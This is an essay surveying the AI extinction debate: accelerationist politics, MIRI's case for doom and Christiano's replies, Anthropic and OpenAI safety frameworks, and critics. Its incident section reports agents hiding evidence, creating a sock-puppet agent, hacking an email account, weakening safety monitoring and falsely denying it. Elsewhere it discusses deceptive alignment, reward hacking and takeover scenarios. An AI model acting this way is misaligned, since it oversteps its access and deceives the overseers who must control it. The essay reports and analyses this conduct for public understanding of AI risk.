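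Investors also pursued these aims through politics. Andreessen backed Donald Trump in 2024, and The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes him as an official adviser to the White House. His firm helped found Leading the Future, a fund that spends on elections. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, became a White House adviser on AI.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models and promised to remove rules that held back AI, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Parts of this programme resemble Verdon's views, but Republicans were cutting regulation long before e/acc existed, and investors would probably have opposed rules that cost them money without it. The movement probably contributed by making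 that opposition sound idealistic and giving officials a word for their opponents. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026 an account linked to the Department of War announced that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

Trump's coalition has never agreed on whether to regulate AI. In August 2025 Joe Allen, who covers technology for the right-wing show War Room, discussed the conservative case for regulation with the NonZero Newsletter. Trump has also wavered. The Associated Press reported on 14 September 2026 that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", but three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19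 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The e/acc movement asked for light regulation, but an AI task force under the head of the intelligence agencies is closer to what its founders feared when they started.

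## Pessimists who expect extinction if superhuman AI is built

Pessimists agree with accelerationists that superhuman AI may arrive soon and would transform the world, but they expect it to kill everyone. The best-known case for this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work, including science and military strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds one with roughly today's techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare's review).

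They mean extinction literally, but they predict it only if superhuman AI is built. Yudkowsky and Soares call the situation "not hopeless" because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. They also don't object to the technology itself. MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence.

They argue that training produces systems that nobody designed in detail, that those systems will have different goals from the ones intended, that people would lose a conflict with a system much more capable than they are, and that nobody would get a second attempt.

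### Nobody designs what a model learns

Engineers write the algorithm that trains a language model, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line. For each batch of training text, the algorithm (gradient descent) calculates how a small change to each of the model's billions of numerical parameters would have improved its predictions, and adjusts them accordingly. The finished model can write essays and computer programs, but nobody can tell from the parameters why it gave a particular answer. MIRI's *The Problem*, an online version of the argument, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who compares writing the algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

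Few researchers dispute this description, but many disagree about how much it implies. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and interpretability researchers may learn to explain neural networks too. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky is "unreasonably pessimistic" about their chances of doing so. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements with him. It responds to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, but the book uses much of the same reasoning.

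MIRI replies that better tools for looking inside a model wouldn't be enough. A model has no separate "badness" circuits to remove, because the planning and persistence that could make it dangerous also make it useful. Developers who train a model not to have dangerous-looking thoughts may only teach it to hide them. This is a good reason to distrust easy fixes, but not knowing how a system works only justifies uncertainty about what it will do. The book's conclusion also requires a reason to expect a terrible outcome.

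### Why the goals would be wrong

MIRI says an AI has a goal if it keeps steering events towards a particular result, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, since it changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. Companies want AI that can complete projects lasting months, and such a system has to work around obstacles in the same way. Those obstacles include people who try to switch it off or give it a new goal.

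Such persistence would be welcome in a system with the right goal, but MIRI thinks developers can't give a system the right goal. It divides the problem into outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that is safe to pursue, and inner alignment, which is getting the system to adopt that goal. The cleaning robot that pushes toys under the sofa shows a failure of outer alignment, because its owner rewarded the wrong thing. If the owner had rewarded exactly the right thing and training had still produced a robot whose goal was an empty house, that would be a failure of inner alignment.

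MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, and its main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire to spread their genes. That taste served them well enough before junk food existed. On this analogy, training an AI to be helpful would give it some mixture of desires that accompanied helpfulness during training but might not lead it to be helpful later.

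Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy, because developers shape a model deliberately and can check the results as they go. He expects that people bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least within the present range of human ability. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar argument directly against the book.

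*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, in the book's online supplement, answers that training differs from evolution in ways that make matters worse. It points out that natural selection had to build the human brain from about 750 megabytes of DNA, and genes that produced real friends were a compact way to produce people who seemed friendly. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need of that shortcut. Predicting friendly text also doesn't require friendliness, just as you can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

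This answer weakens the pessimists' own argument, because if training is so unlike natural selection, the fact that evolution missed its target is weaker evidence that developers will miss theirs. But Christiano's analogy isn't very reassuring, because he expects even careful breeding to fail eventually, at abilities far beyond ours. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently capable system could behave well in training whatever its goals were, since good behaviour would preserve its influence. If so, developers couldn't learn its goals just by watching its behaviour.

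### Could people fight back?

MIRI asks its readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI treats this as the minimum for a superintelligence, because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It concedes that experiments wouldn't speed up as much, but argues that a very fast thinker could rely on careful design and simulation, as the builders of space probes do. Such a thinker could also use tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than human-sized equipment.

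Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, such a system wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals, and people use resources and could build a rival superintelligence. Some optimists reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two sides can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. MIRI points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. MIRI is right, because the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side won't take what it wants.

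*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, treats this step as the weakest in the book. It accepts that AI will give people new capabilities, but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares "wildly overestimate" how transformational it will be and underestimate how easily people could keep control. Verdon's point about slow physical experiments supports this view. The recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month in autumn 2026, so it has become hard to argue that machines can't out-think experts. But mathematics doesn't require laboratories or factories, and defeating humanity probably would.

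Christiano grants that people would almost certainly lose control of the future if extremely powerful unaligned systems were already running, but he doubts Yudkowsky's account of how such systems would appear. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that hides its abilities until it can defeat humanity with nanotechnology. Christiano replies that developers constantly train models to do impressive things, so training would select against a system that held back. He also argues that before any AI could build such technology, weaker systems would either have transformed human research or have killed people in "more boring ways".

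### No second attempt

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method won't work for superintelligence. The supplement to their book, quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides time into Before, when an AI isn't yet able to kill everyone, and After, when it could if it preferred to. Developers have to align the system Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions that nobody could test. MIRI compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by watching them play a board game, when they will play nicely because they know you're watching.

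Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from earlier tries. For example, they can build small models that deceive their trainers and study how to catch them. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Human researchers would then only have to check the AI's ideas, which is usually much easier than coming up with them. Because developers keep training models as the models become more capable, he thinks alignment would never have to survive one enormous jump in ability.

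Pessimists reply that gradual progress adds up to the same total change as one sudden jump. In a discussion of *A non-review*, a defender of the book writes that gradual progress "does not change the need to generalize" from Before to After. The post itself allows that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway to avoid being replaced by later systems, and that its failure would warn everyone. But a system with a 95% chance of success would still be in a situation that no earlier system had faced.

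The plan to use AI for alignment research is also difficult because it is easier to check that a new model is more capable than that it is trustworthy. At some point, a model may be able to build its successor but not align it. A comment published with *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* adds that the plan depends on stopping development at systems that can do research alone but aren't yet much more capable than people.

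### How sure can anyone be?

Many critics find each of these steps plausible but think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too certain of the conclusion. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. If the four steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. For that chance to reach 90%, each step would need a probability of more than 97%.

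Pessimists could object that the steps aren't independent, and that survival also depends on several things going right. MIRI says most possible goals would be bad for people, and compares the outcomes to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Christiano answers that there are several ways to succeed at alignment as well as several ways to fail. So the two sides disagree partly about whether survival or extinction needs a special explanation, and multiplying probabilities can't settle that.

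Christiano also criticizes Yudkowsky's prediction record. Yudkowsky bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and expected advanced AI to come from a small group, not a large industry. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky should make predictions that people with other views wouldn't make, so that everyone could judge whether to trust his intuitions. Christiano also argues that MIRI's failure to solve some alignment problems shows little about how hard they are, because few people had worked on them. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier calls the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and says it contains "premises that aren't fully explained".

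Someone can doubt that superhuman AI would certainly cause extinction and still want to halt its development. A sympathetic reviewer on LessWrong, in *Book Review*, agrees with the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* except that he would put "probably" before "dies". *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that nobody can be more than 90% confident that everything would go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill replied, correctly, that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance. He added that he knew nobody who held that figure and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it. But most people wouldn't board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, so a halt could be justified without near-certainty of extinction, provided there is some reason to think it would reduce the risk more than other measures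 would.

### How the camps read recent incidents

In Toronto in November 2026, Christiano described one of the pessimists' favourite recent examples, a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. By his account, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also hacked a maintainer's email.

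Christiano links such behaviour to the way companies train their models. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Like the cleaning robot, a model trained this way can earn its reward without doing the work, and more capable models find more ways to do so.

OpenAI has published similar cases. Fortune counted 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. ABC News then reported two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

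If persistence is the fault, developers can try to correct it by no longer rewarding agents for finishing a task by forbidden means, giving them clearer limits, and restricting what they can access. On this reading, the Claude agent went much too far in carrying out a task people gave it, and had no secret ambition. The published cases are also a selection from an enormous number of runs, most of which presumably went well.

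Pessimists see the same persistence as a small version of what they predicted, since an agent that lies to a software maintainer to finish its task is treating a person as an obstacle. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a scenario of Christiano's as a larger version of the Hugging Face break-in. In that scenario, rogue agents take control of the company that built them, copy themselves onto outside computers, and finally overthrow the American government.

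The two readings are closer than they look. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts that they will work on a superintelligence. The incidents can't settle that question. Later ones could weaken the pessimists' case if better training reduces misbehaviour even when agents have no sign that anyone is watching, or strengthen it if agents improve only when they can tell that they're in a test.

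### Why MIRI turned from research to advocacy

MIRI spent most of two decades on alignment research before it concluded that the work would take too long. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research programme. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed", and the institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

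MIRI is pessimistic about research largely because it thinks there is too little time. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, but MIRI thinks alignment could easily take "multiple generations of researchers". It also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few experts could tell a real solution from a false one, and many people would have reasons to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas.

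Meanwhile, the public had become easier to persuade. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Later that year Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests, including MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, for their p(doom), or estimated probability of catastrophe. At the start of 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed the change. In May, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) gave the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

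MIRI called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. Lisa Thiergart, a member of its staff, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and company leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

Some readers objected too. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem, which is too few to show that it can't be solved in time. He wrote that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein made the search unnecessary. Another warned that if alignment appeared to make progress in the next few years, MIRI would lose its credibility on everything else. Both had a point, but neither addressed MIRI's worry about time, since it would be reckless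 to plan on a breakthrough even if one could come tomorrow.

### From near-certainty to a coin flip

Christiano was among Yudkowsky's best-informed critics in 2022, but by 2026 he was giving some of the most alarming warnings. He runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gives these warnings as a private citizen. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the American military.

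| Whose estimate | Of what | On what condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction, no date | No aggressive policy response soon | Above 90% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | None stated | About 10% |
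| Hinton, as advice to governments | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | None stated | 10% |
| Hinton, April 2024 | "The existential threat", no date | None stated | Over 50% |

An AI takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. Christiano thinks many people would probably die in one, but he would consider it terrible even if they survived, because people would no longer govern themselves. He has also become more pessimistic. In an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the expected loss from AI at about 10% of the future's value. In 2026, he put the chance of a takeover in the next twelve months alone at 10%.

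In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that the board member changed his mind partly because of recent mathematical results and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The board member sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and thinks no current approach has better than even odds of controlling it.

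Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, told the audience that he had spent his career assuming that machines cleverer than people would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

Pessimists disagree about tactics as well as odds. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI with incrementalists, who think moderate language keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages and would respond to a blunt one. Each side believes what it says and also thinks its own style is more persuasive.

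The pessimists also want different things from governments and companies. MIRI wants a worldwide ban. As a first step, it wants an "off switch", which means tracking the specialised hardware, confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather researchers enhanced human minds, perhaps by copying them into computers, and left alignment to the enhanced minds. Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

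Christiano's immediate proposal is much narrower. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a foreign rival could steal its methods and overtake it. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the security could take six to twelve months. He admits few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it. That wouldn't be enough for MIRI, because any company that hadn't agreed could continue.

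## People who would build advanced AI with safeguards

Many people who take the risk of extinction seriously are AI developers. They think advanced AI is dangerous but that someone will build it regardless, so they want careful developers to be among the leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this position in four long essays published in 2026.

### The case for being in front

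In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It might turn on humanity, work for terrorists or a dictator, or cause mass unemployment. He agrees with the pessimists that it would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

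Amodei disagrees with MIRI about how likely an AI is to make that choice. MIRI expects a capable AI to pursue its goal relentlessly. Amodei says Anthropic's researchers find that models behave in messier ways, because they pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. A model might still imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else. Amodei therefore considers catastrophe a real risk that good training and testing can reduce. His evidence comes from today's models, though, and he admits that they can behave differently in tests than in use.

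He also argues that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He would deny those countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. That would give the democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use some of that time to be careful.

Amodei also thinks a careful company can get others to improve, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is the only source for this account, but other evidence also suggests that companies copy each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety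 frameworks within months of Anthropic publishing its own in September 2023, as Anthropic (2026) points out.

In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate AI research and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He still opposes a halt, and thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

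In November, Anthropic's CEO announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for capabilities research, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

### How a safety framework works

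In a safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and promises certain safeguards if a model has one. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally grouped the safeguards into numbered levels. Level 3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied Level 3 in May 2025.

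OpenAI took similar steps with its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. At that level, a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it didn't restart a large training run until 28 August. It began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before staff could use a new model.

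In September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had classed as critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities. Reaching the critical threshold had delayed the release and changed its terms, as such a framework is meant to do. A pessimist would object that the framework assumes adequate safeguards exist for every level of ability.

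OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned staying within what the user had authorised, and the other reporting what the model had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

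This was real restraint, because OpenAI gave up a finished product in a close race. But the sacrifice was probably modest, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also wrote the tests and set the pass mark itself, so it could have released the model.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's original policy covered training as well as finished models. The company committed to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with its own safety requirements, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

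Anthropic said that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that no one can yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

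The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals for itself and grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, and outside experts review the report in some circumstances.

One executive told TIME more bluntly, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competitors were always likely to be advancing quickly when the time came to pause, so a promise that lapses in that case was never much of a constraint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciated the company's honesty but thought it had replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable.

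Amodei makes a fair point in favour of flexibility in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under a rigid list, he says, rules that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. But a flexible policy depends on the company's judgement, which can change quickly. In mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown less than a month later.

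He wants to solve the problem of competitors with a law that binds them all. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block a model that fails, much as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane. Such a law would remove the excuse Anthropic gave in February, at least among American companies. Anthropic also funds Public First, a political group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

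### Does safety work speed up the race?

The most common objection to Anthropic's strategy is that a safety-minded company at the frontier speeds up the whole field, because each strong model it releases gives its rivals a reason to spend more and test less. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies has been worth the acceleration. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but doubts that the leading company should decide how fast the whole field moves.

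Amodei's reply that others would build the technology nearly as fast is plausible, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, because a company influential enough to change how its rivals handle safety could probably also change how fast they move.

Critics make a similar complaint about safety research, and their best example is training from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. The systems could then learn tasks that nobody knew how to write a scoring rule for. The researchers hoped this would help with alignment. By 2022 OpenAI was using the method on language models, and its testers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the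 original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, came out that November and started a commercial race.

Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have found the method anyway and that researchers needed it as a foundation for harder alignment problems. He is probably right that somebody would have found it, because asking people which answer they prefer is a fairly obvious idea. Still, the episode shows that research sincerely aimed at safety can also make a product much more popular.

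A related suspicion is that many "safety" tests really measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this with 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have had no chat training. They calculated the single factor that best explained the differences in the models' scores on a dozen tests of ability, such as mathematics and common sense. For chat models, it explained about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this factor with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

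| Test | What a safer model does | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids doing harm in adventure games | −49.9% |
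| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −66.8% |

Ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first four tests are hard to tell apart from ordinary ability tests. A company could train a bigger model, score better on all four and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the study calls "safetywashing".

The study compared finished models and didn't trace the effects of any technique, so it doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities. Its treatment of QuALITY, a reading test that researchers borrowed to study whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, is also a little harsh, because a high score was never meant to prove that a model is safe. The negative correlations at the bottom of the table support dedicated safety research, since they suggest that general progress won't fix these faults and may make them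 worse.

Some of the same researchers followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict those beliefs. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. So researchers can measure some kinds of safety separately from ability if they design the test to do so.

### Speeding up defences

Vitalik Buterin proposed "d/acc" in November 2023 as an alternative to e/acc. Buterin (2025), *d/acc*, defines it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He means that people should choose to speed up technologies that protect them, especially those that don't require a powerful authority to run them.

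Buterin's examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts. He also mentions prediction markets and cryptographic proofs that let people confirm facts about themselves without revealing their identity. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive technologies inspired by Buterin's idea.

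The difficulty is telling defence from offence. An air filter is clearly defensive, because it is hard to use in an attack. A model that finds flaws in software is much harder to classify, since a company can use it to repair its systems and a criminal can use it to break into them. Who benefits more depends on who gets the model first and how quickly people install repairs. OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers may well help defenders, but it is not very decentralised, because one company decides whom to trust.

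Defensive technology may also be of little use against a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Coinlive summarises two further proposals from Buterin for that danger. He would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that weren't enough, he would have industrial-scale hardware built with a "soft pause" that let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Verdon would presumably see the second proposal as the kind of central control that e/acc exists to oppose.

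### Dissent inside the companies

Some critics of building advanced AI with safeguards have tried it themselves. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused to sign such an agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI later said it wouldn't enforce the agreements.

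Later letters concerned who controls the companies and their technology. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees joined a public appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from leaving its non-profit's control. OpenAI changed its plan the next month and left the non-profit formally in charge. In February 2026 hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

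Anthropic has had its own dissenters. Jacob Coxon resigned only days before Amodei's September essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell whether the resignation influenced Amodei.

The remaining staff have a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up on AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that one candidate admitted saying they wouldn't be happy. The question may discourage a few people who care only about the money, but most applicants can guess which answer the company wants.

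### Letting outsiders in

Embedded evaluators are meant to let the public rely less on the companies' word and on employees willing to resign. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company give an outside team the same kind of ongoing access employees have, so that the team could check training as well as finished models. He compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

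Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei. Under his plan, the evaluators report incidents, help judge whether a company's models are aligned, and check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises.

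This kind of access matters most for promises to slow down, which outsiders can't easily check. For example, a rival without someone inside Anthropic couldn't tell whether the company waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. Amodei describes that wait as a small first step towards a speed limit that would stop AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance.

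The public still has to take some things on trust. Anthropic may redact its published risk reports to comply with the law or to protect public safety, privacy or its intellectual property, though the outside experts who review them see all or nearly all of the text. Embedded evaluators only check and report, so the company still decides whether to stop.

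## People who think the extinction debate is mistaken

Accelerationists, pessimists and cautious developers mostly agree that AI will soon surpass people and change the world quickly. Two other groups reject that starting point. One thinks AI will change society about as slowly as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. The other thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI companies are already doing. The two groups also disagree with each other. Audrey Watters, a technology critic in the second group, rejects even the first group's name for AI, "normal technology", in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

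### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough, and that its large effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

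They distinguish between what AI can do and how far people have put it to use. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People then adopt the products and gradually reorganise their work around them, a process called diffusion. Inventions can come suddenly, but there are limits to how fast the later stages can happen. For example, factory owners gained little from electric power at first. The benefits took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because owners had to redesign their factories and change how they hired and trained people.

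When mistakes have serious consequences, even building the product is slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more places and so collect better data, but this took over two decades because developers could not freely test unsafe cars on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust exam results as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that exam mostly rewards memorised knowledge, and much of a lawyer's hardest work has no single right answer.

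Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence by itself would let an AI take over. They argue that it would need power, the ability to change its surroundings, and that people got most of their power from tools and knowledge. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate. Pessimists doubt that anyone could stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they worry about its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep an AI from gaining power with methods engineers already use, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and making its actions reversible.

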